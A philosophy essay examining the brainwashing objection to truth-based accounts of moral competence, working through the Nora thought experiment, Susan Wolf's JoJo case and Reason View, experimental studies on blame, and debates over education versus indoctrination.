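# Brainwashing as an objection to truth-based accounts of moral competence

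## The brainwashing objection and what it is aimed at

The brainwashing objection is an argument in moral philosophy against truth-based accounts of moral competence, which hold that a person is morally competent when her values are the right ones, or when she can work out what is right and act on it. According to the objection, one person could in principle produce exactly this condition in another by brainwashing her, and a theory that counts the result as competence must be mistaken. Much of the material for this debate comes from the literature on free will, where philosophers have long argued over whether manipulated people are responsible for what they do.

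### Nora

Nora is a callous adult. When a neighbour falls on the stairs outside her flat, she steps over him, and it does not trouble her afterwards. Later she acquires good values, and the four versions of the case differ in how this happens.

In the *bare case*, a team of neuroscientists secretly alters Nora's brain overnight, giving her only true moral beliefs and motives to match. The next time the neighbour falls, she helps him because she now believes that leaving him would be wrong and she wants to do what is right. If he asks her why it would be wrong, she can only repeat that it would. In the *full case*, the team also gives her a grasp of the reasons and the ability to revise her values. She can explain that the man is in pain and that helping him takes a minute, and if she learns that he would rather manage alone, she changes her mind about what to do. In the *taught case*, an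 acquaintance sets out, unasked, to change Nora by argument and example, and in time she reaches the same values. In the *consented case*, Nora asks the neuroscientists in advance for the change that they make in the full case.

Comparing the bare case with the full one shows what understanding contributes, and comparing the full case with the consented one shows what Nora's agreement contributes. The taught case differs from the full case in method, but also in that argument is slow and Nora can answer back.

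Her story adapts a 1995 one by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, retells it with a student called Beth, whose professor wants her to give up her hobbies and friends for her studies. When he fails to persuade her, he has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about school and less about everything else. Beth, surprised by her new desire, weighs the reasons for and against a camping trip she had planned, and stays home to study. Because Nora's new values are better than her old ones, and not just different like Beth's, her case challenges theories that Beth's does not.

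The gap between the bare case and the full case is wider than it looks, and hard to detect from outside. Cardiff University's *True Believers?* (2024) discusses a ten-year-old street preacher who appeared on a television talk show. When the host invited him to explain in his own words the Bible passages he shouted at passers-by, he replied that "it means just what it says". When a woman in the audience asked him to explain it to her as if she had never heard of the Bible, he answered with another passage. He apparently could give no reasons for what he believed. But a child can learn reasons by rote as easily as verses, so the essay requires more, namely that the believer has scrutinised the reasons himself. In the full case, then, the neuroscientists must give Nora a real grasp of why cruelty is wrong, not just a stock of prepared answers. It is open to question whether anyone can give her,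 while she sleeps, reasons that have passed her own scrutiny.

### The terms

*Moral competence* is the standing ability to recognise what is right and be guided by it. On R. Jay Wallace's version, as Russell (2024) sets it out in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, it consists of the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour in the light of them. Other accounts equate competence with having the right values. That differs from having the ability, because someone might have the right view on every question she has met so far and no means of getting the next one right. The notion also matters outside this argument. In Philosophy Talk's radio discussion *Neuroscience and Free Will*, Daniel Dennett said moral competence was the most important thing to him in the whole debate about free will.

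A *truth-based account* makes moral competence depend on the truth of a person's values, or on her ability to reach true ones, and not on how she acquired them. The best-known philosopher with a similar view is Susan Wolf, who ties responsibility to the ability to act in accordance with "the True and the Good".

*Brainwashing* here means changing someone's beliefs or values without her agreement, by means that get around her own judgement. Philosophers often call getting around someone's judgement "bypassing". Cyr uses bypassing to distinguish Beth's case from coercion, which works by threats, and from everyday manipulation, which works by deceiving people or playing on their emotions. Threats and lies work through the victim's deliberation. Because brainwashing is defined as happening without the person's agreement, the consented case is not brainwashing, even though the neuroscientists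 do exactly the same thing to Nora's brain as in the full case.

Human rights law also protects *freedom of conscience*, the freedom to form, hold and revise one's own moral convictions without coercion or interference. This definition leaves open what a conscience is. In *The Significance and Complexity of Conscience*, Coady (2023) argues that the concept is complex and that none of its components can stand in for the whole.

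*Consent* is agreement that a person gives beforehand, knowing what the change will be and free to refuse it. Approval given afterwards is not consent. In the full case, Nora may well wake up glad of what happened, but she now judges it by values that the neuroscientists installed.

### Coherent, true and desirable

Nora's new values are coherent, true and desirable, so the objection does not depend on their being muddled or harmful.

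Truths cannot contradict one another, so *coherent* has to mean more than consistent. Values cohere when the person who holds them understands how they relate to each other and which takes priority when they compete. A doctor's values could be true and desirable without being coherent. Suppose she correctly believes that honesty and kindness both matter, and her patients are better off because she cares about both, but she treats them as unconnected rules. On Monday she bluntly tells a frightened man his prognosis, on Tuesday she lies to another about his, and she cannot explain why she treated them differently.

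A person's values are *true* when the things she takes to be right, wrong or worth caring about really are so. A fisherman might believe that his river is a sacred being to which he owes restraint, and live consistently by that belief, with the good result that his village never overfishes. If he owes the river nothing, his values are false even though they are coherent and desirable.

Whether a value is *desirable* depends on how holding it affects the holder and other people. Suppose it is true that one may break a promise when the stakes are high enough. A man believes this, and it fits with his other beliefs, but he is very bad at judging when the stakes are high enough. Everyone, including him, would be better off if he believed it was always wrong to break a promise. His values are coherent and true, but not desirable for him to hold.

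Strictly, a truth-based account requires only truth. The objector adds the other two features so that no one can avoid the objection by attributing Nora's incompetence to confusion or bad consequences.

### The argument

In numbered steps the objection runs as follows.

1. On a truth-based account, anyone whose values are coherent, true and desirable is morally competent, however she came by them.
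2. Brainwashing could produce such values.
3. So, on a truth-based account, brainwashing could make someone morally competent.
4. Brainwashing violates freedom of conscience, whatever values it produces.
5. No acceptable account of moral competence counts the product of such a violation as competence.
6. So truth-based accounts are false.

Philosophers have mostly made these points separately, and about freedom or responsibility more than about competence. Sider comes close to the first half in *Wolf on Freedom*, a handout for an introductory course. Wolf describes JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up to share his father's cruelty, and argues that he is not responsible for what he does. Sider observes that her view implies an asymmetry between "good brainwashing" and "bad brainwashing": JoJo's upbringing took away his freedom and Sider's own did not, solely because what JoJo learned was morally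 incorrect. Sider presents this as a consequence of the view, but does not say that it refutes the view. The consequence is hardly embarrassing when good values come from an ordinary decent childhood, but it becomes uncomfortable when secret surgery produces the same values. Wolf's own words support the clause "however she came by them" in step 1. Responsible people, in a phrase that Russell quotes, "need simply to be a certain way", whether or not it was in their power to become so.

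Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, a review of Wolf's book, give a case with a good outcome. Martha sees a child drowning and saves him, but only because another woman, Maxine, has secretly put a device in Martha's brain and uses it to control her decisions. They say that Martha is presumably not responsible for the rescue. The case supports the objection less than one might expect, because Maxine's device produces the decision directly, whatever Martha cares about, whereas Nora's decisions come from values she now has. Fischer and Ravizza also allow that Wolf could agree about Martha, since Wolf can restrict her claim to *some* of the people who cannot help acting well.

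Step 1 fits accounts that equate competence with having the right values. A philosopher who thinks competence is an ability will reject the step as written, because she takes the right values to be at most a sign of competence. To challenge her view, the objector has to use the full case and claim that brainwashing could produce the ability too. The word "acceptable" in step 5 is ambiguous. If it means "acceptable as a theory of what competence is", step 6 follows. If step 5 means only that we dislike the theory's implications, step 6 does not follow, because the theory could still be true.

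### Two complaints about Nora

Someone who objects to Nora's story may mean either of two things. The first is that Nora is not morally competent, because whatever the neuroscientists put into her head is not an ability to tell right from wrong. The second is that Nora is competent, but the neuroscientists wronged her by making her so. People easily confuse the two, but only the first is inconsistent with a truth-based account, which is a theory of what competence consists in and implies nothing about what anyone is permitted to do to produce it.

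Cyr separates the corresponding questions about Beth. He thinks the professor clearly wronged her, though he notes that some may disagree, and he mentions as grounds that the treatment undermines her autonomy or uses her as a mere means. He treats whether she is responsible for letting down her friends as a further question, on which philosophers disagree.

Step 4 supports the claim that the neuroscientists wronged Nora. Step 5 infers from this that she is incompetent, and for most kinds of competence that would be a bad inference. Parents who bully a child through ten years of piano practice may seriously wrong her, but at twenty she can still play the piano. The objector therefore needs to explain why moral competence is different. Perhaps it includes being, in some sense, the author of one's own convictions, and brainwashing destroys that authorship. This is a respectable idea, but it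 makes the objection depend on Nora's lack of authorship rather than on the violation of her freedom of conscience. If lightning had rearranged her brain in the same way, she would lack authorship just as much, even though nobody would have violated that freedom.

The objector also cannot conclude that Beth lacks moral competence just because many philosophers judge that she is not responsible for skipping the trip. She noticed her new desire, weighed her options and chose. One can think her perfectly competent and still excuse her because of what the professor did, since competence may be necessary for responsibility without being sufficient for it.

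### The word "brainwashing" and why possibility is enough

The English word dates from September 1950, early in the Korean War, when the journalist Edward Hunter used it in a Miami newspaper. Pick's *The history of brainwashing* says that Hunter, who had worked in wartime intelligence and then with the CIA, coined the term or, more accurately, popularised it. Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America* reproduces the headline, which was about tactics that forced Chinese people into the Communist Party. The word translates the Mandarin *xi-nao*, "wash brain". Made in China Journal's *China and the Political Myth of ‘Brainwashing’* agrees that the concept has a Chinese origin, though not quite the one that Cold War writers supposed. Early in the twentieth century, Chinese intellectuals had used the term approvingly, to mean modernising one's way of thinking.

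Americans soon applied the word to their own prisoners of war in Korea. Some had cooperated with their captors, and a few had defected. The evidence that the captors had any special power over the mind was poor. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed returning prisoners from 1953, found that their thinking soon went back to normal, and a 1956 US Army report found no conclusively documented case of a brainwashed American prisoner in Korea.

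From the 1970s the argument moved to new religious movements. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church for almost seven years and rejected the brainwashing explanation, because many people who came to its recruitment meetings never joined and many who joined later left. Benjamin Zablocki, another sociologist, thought the experience must be genuine because so many former members had described it. In *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, Kent and Lindquist (2019) attribute part of the deadlock to scholars using the word in different senses. Some mean a psychological condition, the coercive elimination of a person's individuality, while others mean a social programme of punishment, forced confession, isolation, hard labour and intense study of doctrine. The two camps also disagree about how far such treatment restricts free will.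 Kent took part in the dispute, so his account is not neutral. But the ambiguity is real, because a researcher can show that such a programme existed without showing that it changed what anyone believed.

They also quote Lifton's remark that the Chinese Communists saw what outsiders considered coercion as "morally uplifting". The people who ran these programmes thought they were instilling good values. Nora's neuroscientists also aim to instil good values, but in their case the values really are good and the method works.

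No one has ever had such a method, but the argument doesn't need one to exist. A truth-based account is a claim about what competence *is*, so it has to hold for every possible person, and one who meets its conditions without being competent is enough to refute it. Philosophers use the same kind of argument against Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will, on which a person acts freely if her desires have the right structure when she acts. Cyr explains in *Carving a Life From Legacy* (2018) that the popular objection is that a manipulated person could have that structure and still seem unfree. The standard manipulation case, which *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) describes, is as ambitious as Nora's, with the manipulator instilling a comprehensive set of desires and values by conditioning or social engineering.

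Two limits remain. First, the failures of real brainwashers show only that brainwashing is difficult, which is no objection to the thought experiment, but if a person can have moral understanding only by working it out for herself, no technology could install it and the full case would be impossible. Second, the word "brainwashing" may influence our reactions to cases so far from experience. It began as a Cold War alarm and is still used to dismiss opponents, so a reader who hears that scientists brainwashed Nora may have decided against them before learning what they did.

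### Where the replies are aimed

Defenders of truth-based accounts can concede the bare case without weakening their position much. They reject step 1 as too crude and say that competence requires an understanding of moral reasons, or an ability to respond to them, and that Nora has neither in the bare case. The full case is harder to dismiss this way, so they challenge step 2 instead. They argue that either no one could install that much, or a process that left Nora with a working grasp of the reasons would be closer to an odd form of education than to brainwashing.

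One could reply to step 4 that freedom of conscience protects a person's search for moral truth, so giving her the truth does not violate that freedom. This is a bold claim about the full case. The consented case does not affect step 4, since it is not brainwashing, but it shows whether people who object to the full case object to the method or only to the lack of consent.

The remaining replies concern step 5, and the free will literature offers two models for them. Cyr reports that some philosophers respond to cases like Beth's by adding a condition about history to their theories, so that a person with the wrong sort of past is not responsible. A defender who did the same for competence could agree that Nora is not competent, but would have to give up the words "however she came by them" and the idea that truth is all that counts. Other philosophers accept that Beth is responsible despite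 what the professor did. A defender who followed them would say that Nora is competent even though the neuroscientists wronged her, and that step 5 is false.

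## Accounts that tie moral competence to truth

A defender who says that Nora is competent whatever her past has to explain why truth should matter to competence. Many theories of responsibility don't require it. On these theories, a person is responsible for her actions when they express what she cares about, whether or not she cares about the right things. Susan Wolf argued that on these theories the wrong people count as responsible, and she brought in truth to correct this.

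### The real self

The theories that Wolf criticised were developed in response to cases like kleptomania. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Early compatibilists such as Hobbes thought an action was free if the agent's own will caused it. But a kleptomaniac steals because she wants to, and she does not seem free. Frankfurt answered that she may want to steal and also want not to be moved by that desire, and that she acts freely only when she acts on desires she wants to act on. Gary Watson gave the same role to a person's values, meaning her judgements about what is good. Wolf called this family of theories the Real Self View, or sometimes the deep-self view.

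Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, defend the real-self view and explain its appeal. To blame someone for an act is to find fault with *her*, which would be unfair if the act had not come from her. The view also doesn't require her to be responsible for the self that acts, which would be impossible because she would have to have created that self. She only needs to be able to reflect on her impulses and govern them.

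Wolf thought that this only postponed the problem. A woman can step back from the values her parents gave her and ask whether she really wants them, but, as Wolf remarks in a passage Sider quotes, the "I" that steps back is a product of those same parents. Requiring her values to be coherent would not help, because a thorough upbringing can instil a coherent set as easily as a muddled one.

### JoJo and sanity

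JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small, undeveloped country. As a boy he accompanies his father through the day's work and takes him as a model. As an adult he sends people to prison, to death or to the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he emphatically answers yes. He therefore meets every condition of the Real Self View, yet Wolf finds it "dubious at best" that he is responsible for what he does.

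If JoJo were not responsible because he did not create his own deepest self, everyone would be excused, since nobody has created their own. Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, proposed requiring sanity instead of self-creation. She kept the Real Self View's conditions and added that the deep self must be sane. She took the idea from the M'Naghten rule in criminal law, under which a defendant is sane if he knows what he is doing and knows whether it is right or wrong. Sanity in her sense is the ability "to recognize and appreciate the world for what it is", including what is right and wrong in it. JoJo lacks that ability. Other people did not choose their upbringing either, but theirs left them able to see where their values were mistaken and to correct them.

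JoJo's childhood caused his insanity, but it is not part of what makes him insane by this definition. A man with exactly the same mind and a kind father would be just as insane. For the same reason, the definition gives no grounds for objecting to how Nora acquired her values. It also leads Wolf to a conclusion many readers will dislike, that the slaveowners of the 1850s and the Nazis of the 1930s were not fully responsible for what they did. She argues that their societies encouraged their actions and left them with mistaken values they could not help having.

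Some of Wolf's opponents accept her verdict on JoJo and try to accommodate it. *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, a paper on the deep-self side, holds that the standard versions of the theory wrongly imply that he is responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker reject the verdict, partly because of what they found when they asked people about JoJo.

### The Reason View

In her 1990 book *Freedom within Reason*, Wolf gave a fuller account of the ability that JoJo lacks, describing it as the ability to act in accordance with Reason. She placed this Reason View between the Real Self View, which she thought requires too little, and what she called the Autonomy View, which she thought requires too much. On the Autonomy View, a responsible person must be the ultimate source of her own values. Fischer and Ravizza set out the dilemma that Wolf finds in this. Either something made the person what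 she is, and then she is not the ultimate source, or nothing did, and it is hard to make sense of a self that accounts for itself completely. Wolf also thinks this kind of independence would not be worth having, since it would include the power to act against every reason one could see.

Wolf uses "Reason" to mean whatever faculties will, in most circumstances, help us form true beliefs and good values. A responsible person must be able to know what is right and to act on that knowledge. For Wolf, being able to do something means having the skills and knowledge it takes, with nothing preventing their use. A competent person can still behave badly. In one of Wolf's examples, which Russell describes, a professor called Rose watches television when she ought to be marking papers. Rose can recognise what she ought to be doing, and nothing stops her from doing it, so she is responsible for acting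 badly and we can fairly blame her.

Wolf's truth requirement is less demanding than it sounds. She thinks that Reason constrains values but does not completely settle them, so two competent people may live by different values, and Nora's neuroscientists would have some choice about which values to give her. A competent person also does not have to be aware of every reason, only enough for the purposes at hand, and Wolf concedes that it is hard to say how much is enough. Fischer and Ravizza report that her view conflicts only with strong forms of anti-objectivism, which hold that no standard independent of the agent could show one set of values to be better than another.

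Wolf requires the ability to do the right thing *for the right reason*. The obvious reason for helping a man who has fallen downstairs is that he is hurt, but in the bare case Nora helps him only because it is right. Even if wanting to do what is right is a perfectly good reason, she has no faculty that would lead her to good values in most circumstances. Suppose her neighbour asks her to keep his fall a secret from his daughter, who is deciding whether he can go on living alone. If the neuroscientists did not give Nora a belief about whether to agree, she has no way of working it out. She is therefore not competent on the Reason View. In the full case she has the faculties and nothing prevents her from using them, so on the same view she is competent.

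### Praise without alternatives

Wolf (1980) had already argued in *Asymmetrical freedom* that a person who does the wrong thing is responsible only if she could have done otherwise, but a person who does the right thing for the right reasons is responsible even if she could not. This asymmetry also follows from the Reason View. Watson, quoted by Russell, said that calling it "unorthodox" was an understatement, and that as far as he knew only Wolf and Dana Nelkin accepted it.

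Wolf describes a woman who sees a boy drowning and dives in without deliberating. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have stayed on the beach. It seems absurd to praise her less for that. Wolf argues that praise and blame both require the same ability, which is to do the right thing for the right reasons. The swimmer shows that she has this ability by using it, whereas a person who does wrong has it only if she could have done right instead.

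Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher, would have disagreed. An ancient author had said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replied that, taken literally, this praised Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. His point seems even stronger for Nora, because neuroscientists made her constitution. But even if they deserve credit for every kind thing she does, that need not reduce the credit she deserves. The swimmer's mother may deserve praise for teaching her daughter to care about strangers, and the daughter still deserves just as much praise for diving in.

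*Freedom and Reason*, a paper on Wolf's 1980 article, argues that her position depends on whether a person who acts freely must have several courses of action open to her, and whether she must be the ultimate source of what she does. Wolf answers no to both questions. In the full case Nora can revise her values, so she may have as many alternatives as anyone else. She is clearly not the ultimate source of her values, but an objector who thinks this matters has to explain how the rest of us differ from her in this respect.

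### Criticism of the asymmetry

Fischer and Ravizza agree with Wolf about the swimmer but disagree with her about wrongdoers. They imagine a man, Joe, who has decided to push a child off a pier. Max, who also wants the child dead, worries that Joe may lose his nerve, and has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that will make him go through with it if he wavers. Joe never wavers, so Max never uses the device. Joe could not have done otherwise, but he is surely as much to blame as he would have been without Max. If so, blame, like praise, does not require alternatives.

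They think Wolf generalised from too narrow a range of cases. Her examples of people who cannot help acting badly include kleptomaniacs and victims of terrible childhoods. In each example, the factor that excuses the person also helps produce the action, whereas Max's device does not.

Wolf might retreat to a more cautious claim she makes elsewhere, that people do not deserve blame when their own *psychology* determines them to act badly. This would not cover Joe, whose psychology did not determine him to push the child. Fischer and Ravizza respond by changing the story so that Max implants an irresistible desire that will take over only if Joe hesitates. They still think Joe is to blame. Wolf could instead limit her claim to cases where whatever makes an action inevitable also helps to bring it about. Fischer and Ravizza allow that the claim may then be true, but they call it "highly attenuated"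 and doubt that it would reassure anyone who worries about determinism. The limited claim is still all Wolf needs for the brainwashing objection. Nora's neuroscientists actually made her good, rather than standing by in case she failed to become good by herself, so what they did is part of the explanation of every kind act that follows.

Determinism raises a further difficulty. Wolf thinks that Rose could have marked her papers even if the laws of physics made it inevitable that she would not, because physical laws, unlike an upbringing such as JoJo's, do not prevent her from using her abilities. Russell reports Wallace's objection that an incompatibilist will ask why physical impossibility is so different from paralysis, and adds that a critic could also doubt the psychological half of the distinction, since Rose may have some unknown feature that fully explains why she stayed in front of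 the television. If such features are possible, we can never know that anyone deserves blame.

These are serious problems for Wolf's account of blame, but a truth-based account of competence can survive them. Wallace himself also requires the power to grasp and apply moral reasons, but he asks when it would be *fair* to hold someone responsible, and he does not make blame depend on whether she had alternatives. Fischer and Ravizza argued in a later book that kleptomaniacs lack responsibility because their rational powers are impaired, and that whether they could have done otherwise is irrelevant. One can accept all this, reject the asymmetry, and still hold that competence is an ability to recognise what is really right.

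### Competence in other people's eyes, and in conversation

In *Freedom and Value* (1987), Paul Benson argued that a free agent needs what he called normative competence, the ability to appreciate the standards by which other people may judge her conduct and to apply them to her own choices. He later used the idea to explain what is wrong with oppressive socialisation. One of his examples is a college student who does well in her studies and has plenty of friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have the right look.

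Whether Benson's account is truth-based depends on which standards the agent has to appreciate. If they are the standards of the people around her, then JoJo might be highly competent at his father's court, and competence doesn't depend on truth. The example of the student suggests a stronger requirement, because she understands the prevailing standard of beauty very well but has difficulty seeing that it is a bad measure of her worth.

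Benson's competence is an ability on either reading, but whether Nora has it in the bare case depends on the reading. She can predict quite reliably what decent people would condemn, because her beliefs match theirs, and on one reading that is enough. The other reading also requires her to be able to tell a good standard from a bad one, which she can't do because she has no grounds for accepting one and rejecting the other. In the full case she is competent on both readings.

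Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's *Freedom in Belief and Desire* (1996) begins with what people assume when they argue seriously. Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is safe each assume that there is something they ought to believe about it, and that the other can recognise what the evidence supports and change her mind accordingly. If one discovered that the other engineer could not respond to evidence, she would stop arguing with her and try to keep her away from the bridge. Pettit and Smith hold that people make the same assumptions when they discuss what to want and what to do. On their account, freedom consists in living up to these assumptions. They call this freedom "orthonomy", being ruled by what is right, in contrast to autonomy, being ruled by oneself.

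Pettit and Smith's orthonomy is also an ability to reach the right answer. The engineer who is wrong about the bridge is free as long as she can respond to the evidence. Their account is about freedom, not specifically moral competence, but it is easy to apply to Nora. In the bare case she is not free in their sense, because no one can reason with her about right and wrong. In the full case people can, and much more easily than they could the week before. So if Nora was incapable of responding to other people's suffering before the operation, the account implies that the neuroscientists made her freer. That is an odd thing to say about a woman whose brain they altered while she was asleep, and people tend to be suspicious when someone excuses such an act by saying it was for the other person's freedom. An objector may find orthonomy an easier target than Wolf's sanity, because Wolf can say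 that being sane is different from being free of interference.

### Which accounts step 1 describes

Wolf, Wallace, Benson, and Pettit and Smith all treat moral competence as an ability, so step 1 of the objection does not describe their accounts fairly. It fits only an account that equates competence with having the right values, and such an account implies that Nora is competent in the bare case, which is hard to believe. Wolf comes closest to step 1, because she thinks that doing the right thing for the right reasons shows that a person is able to do so. But Nora can have true values in the bare case without ever acting for the right reasons.

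A fairer version of the step would be that anyone who can recognise what is right and act on it is competent, *however she acquired that ability*. All these philosophers could accept this, provided that Benson's standards have to be good ones. But on this version a person does not need true values to be competent, because she may hold false ones now and still be able to correct them.

Nora's callousness before the operation does not alone show whether she was morally competent. If she would have seen, after a minute's thought, that stepping over her neighbour was wrong, she was like Rose, a competent person behaving badly, and the neuroscientists changed her values without making her competent. She is a counterexample to Wolf only if she was more like JoJo, unable to see what was wrong with leaving the man there.

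### What people say about JoJo and Huck Finn

Wolf's argument against the Real Self View relies on the judgement that JoJo is not responsible, which she expects her readers to share. When Faraci and Shoemaker taught the case, their students found it hard to believe that JoJo could not see that torture was wrong, and were persuaded only when the story put him on an island with no news from outside. Faraci and Shoemaker then ran an experiment at Bowling Green State University. They gave three groups of thirty students different descriptions of JoJo and asked each student to rate how blameworthy he was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). They asked about blame because "moral responsibility" is a philosopher's term that other people understand in many different ways.

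The control description presented JoJo as a sadistic dictator who endorsed his own cruelty, and did not mention his childhood. The average rating was 5.8, and half of the students chose 7. For Wolf's story, with the added detail that the country was entirely cut off from the outside world, the average was significantly lower, at 4.77 (p = .023), but no student thought JoJo blameless. In the third description, JoJo also spent a year in a developed country at the age of twenty-one and learned that other leaders treat their subjects with respect because they value their lives. Faraci and Shoemaker had predicted that people would blame him more if he had come across an alternative to his father's values, but the average was 4.93, not significantly different from 4.77.

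The results are awkward for both sides. Most students blamed JoJo quite heavily, contrary to what Wolf expected. But a year among decent rulers made no difference to the ratings, perhaps because the students assumed that JoJo was incapable of learning from it. Faraci and Shoemaker consider this possibility and reply that failing to know that cruelty is wrong is not the same as being *unable* to know it. Students may have blamed JoJo for missing chances to find out, while making some allowance for how hard his childhood had made it. The distinction is a good one, but we cannot tell from the ratings which explanation is right, since nobody asked the students whether JoJo could have learned. Faraci and Shoemaker also admit that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect of his year abroad.

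They also raise a more philosophical objection. Calling JoJo insane because he cannot see that torture is wrong seems to presuppose moral facts that sane people perceive much as they perceive physical objects, and many philosophers reject such facts. This objection has some force against the 1987 sanity condition, but less against the Reason View, because Wolf assumes so little about the objectivity of values in her 1990 book.

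In *Huck vs. Jojo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) extended the question to praise. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned from everyone around him that helping a slave escape is stealing. He helps Jim escape anyway, and expects to go to hell for it. The experiment replaced Huck with Tom, an invented white man and convinced racist who sees a black man trip and fall. In half the versions, Tom grew up in New Orleans, where he learned to respect all people equally, and became a racist as an adult. In the other half, he grew up on an isolated island in the bayous of Louisiana, where he learned racism as a child.

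When Tom spat on the man, the average blame rating out of 7 was 6.68 for the New Orleans Tom (84 people) and 5.40 for the island Tom (another 84). When Tom went against his beliefs and helped the man up, the average praise rating was 4.28 for the New Orleans Tom (85 people) and 5.40 for the island Tom (83 people), who is most like Huck. Both differences were significant (p < .001). A racist upbringing therefore reduced the blame for spitting and increased the praise for helping. If it had simply made Tom less responsible for whatever he did, it should have reduced both.

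Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that such an upbringing makes it harder to see what is right. They compare Tom to someone who has learned since childhood that a drawing shows a duck, when it can equally well be seen as a rabbit. We do not think badly of him for missing the rabbit, and we are impressed if he spots it. They add that praise and blame may lie on a single scale, on which a bad upbringing moves a person away from complete blame whether he acts well or badly. That is possible, but no participant used such a scale, since each rated either blame or praise. The praise ratings also have a simpler explanation. The New Orleans Tom had learned better and chose to become a racist, and people may have held this against him even when he helped.

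Findings like these are relevant to Wolf because she appeals to what people would ordinarily say about JoJo, but they cannot show what competence is. A participant who gives JoJo a 5 may think that he is fully competent and deserves some sympathy, or that he is only partly competent, or may not have considered his competence at all. Everyone in these stories who had a distorted upbringing learned something false from it, so the ratings do not show how people would judge a person in Nora's position. At the end of their second paper, Faraci and Shoemaker propose an experiment that would come closer to testing this. Both Toms would be taught to believe that people are equal, one in greater isolation than the other, and both would help the man up because of that belief. If people then praised the isolated Tom less, they would be responding to something other than the truth of his values.

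## Whether instilling true values is brainwashing or education

According to step 2 of the objection, brainwashing could give someone true values. One reply is that this is impossible, because a process that reliably leads people to true values is education, however strange it looks. People don't call a good physics course brainwashing, for example, even though nearly all its students leave it with the same beliefs.

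So far, brainwashing has meant bypassing someone's judgement without her agreement, whether or not the values instilled are true. The reply therefore changes the definition, but that alone does little to answer the objection. Even if everyone agreed to call the full case education, the objector could say that this kind of education violates freedom of conscience, and the rest of the argument would be unaffected. The defender has to show that instilling true values lacks what we object to in brainwashing.

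### Dennett on competence

Daniel Dennett might seem to hold this view. He treats responsibility as a matter of competence. According to a Bowdoin College news report on one of his lectures, he said that responsibility depends on whether your brain has the competence of a moral agent "at the relevant time". He also criticised Mele's claims about how much a person's history matters in *Freedom Evolves* (2003). The book's ninth chapter discusses brainwashing and education.

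Dennett and Caruso (2021), in *Just Deserts*, debate whether anyone can deserve praise or blame, and Dennett describes some of the relevant skills. A mature person looks for her own weaknesses and works around them. She gets glasses if she needs them, takes her medication, stays off the road when forecasters warn of black ice, and would hire "kindly neuroscientists when they become available". She needs the truth because she cannot work around a danger she does not know about. But this truth concerns facts, and Dennett does not claim that any process that produces true values counts as education.

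He even allows that people can become competent with no education at all. A feckless young man might have a coach who makes him work, or he might nearly die and come out with a stronger character. Caruso thinks either event only replaces one piece of luck with another, but the brush with death is clearly not teaching. A defender who agrees with Dennett therefore does not need the reply. She can instead reject step 5 and count Nora as competent despite the brainwashing.

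Dennett also has a reason to object to what they did. Sam Harris said that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, agrees but adds that loving your strings involves protecting them from people who would turn you into a puppet, which requires keeping your thinking private. Nora could not keep her thinking private from the people rewriting it, and she would have lost no more privacy if they had been writing lies.

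### Four marks of indoctrination

Philosophers of education have argued for decades about what separates indoctrination from other teaching. In *Prohibition, Accommodation or Transformation?*, a thesis on faith schools, Wareham (2017) sorts their answers into four types, which distinguish indoctrination by its method, its content, the teacher's intention or the outcome.

Indoctrination differs from brainwashing. An indoctrinator teaches, in that he tries to get someone to learn something, and Wareham excludes from indoctrination beliefs that come from a machine or a "wonder drug". Nora learned nothing in her sleep, so on this usage her neuroscientists did not indoctrinate her, let alone educate her. Indoctrination also concerns beliefs, whereas conditioning concerns feelings and behaviour. A conditioned man may feel disgust at something he knows is perfectly all right. The neuroscientists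 gave Nora both beliefs and motives. Still, each of the four marks gives a reason to condemn a way of changing someone's mind, and any of them might apply to surgery.

On the *method* view, certain techniques, such as drilling, rote learning or forbidding questions, are indoctrination. But teachers drill children in their times tables without indoctrinating them, and a cult leader can indoctrinate her followers by manipulating their emotions while welcoming all their questions. David Cooper suggested that drilling is indoctrination only when a rational method is available. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena (2009) replied that one could teach the times tables entirely by reasoning about multiplication, and that teachers use memorisation only because it is convenient. Indoctrination could instead be defined as any method that bypasses reason, but Wareham thinks this definition describes the effect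 on the pupil rather than a technique.

On the *content* view, a teacher can indoctrinate people only with doctrines, which are sweeping and momentous beliefs that are false, irrational or at least not known to be true. The reply about education resembles this view because it also judges the process by what the pupil ends up believing. John White's counterexample is a teacher who wants a child to believe that Melbourne is the capital of Australia, and who may therefore have to teach him never to look at a map. The teacher is indoctrinating the child, even though the belief is too trivial to be a doctrine. If the teacher used the same methods to convince him that the capital is Canberra, the belief would be true, but the teacher would have treated him just as badly.

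White himself favoured defining indoctrination by the teacher's *intention*. In his view, a teacher indoctrinates if she means the child to believe something so firmly that nothing will shake it. Callan and Arena object that a teacher may prove to her class that 2 is the only even prime number, and nothing will shake that belief either, though she hasn't indoctrinated anyone. I. A. Snook's version avoids this objection, because his indoctrinator wants pupils to believe something *regardless of the evidence*. But a sincere fanatic doesn't want that. He thinks all the evidence is on his side, and he may close his pupils' minds without intending to.

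Callan and Arena therefore look at the *outcome*, and Wareham agrees. In their view, the victim of indoctrination is closed-minded, meaning that she cannot or will not give due weight to reasons against her belief because she is too attached to it emotionally. Wareham adds that the closed-mindedness must result directly from teaching. He gives the example of Lorna Morello, a character in the television series *Orange Is the New Black*, who went on one date with a man and is convinced, whatever he says, that he is her fiancé. Nobody taught her that, so nobody indoctrinated her.

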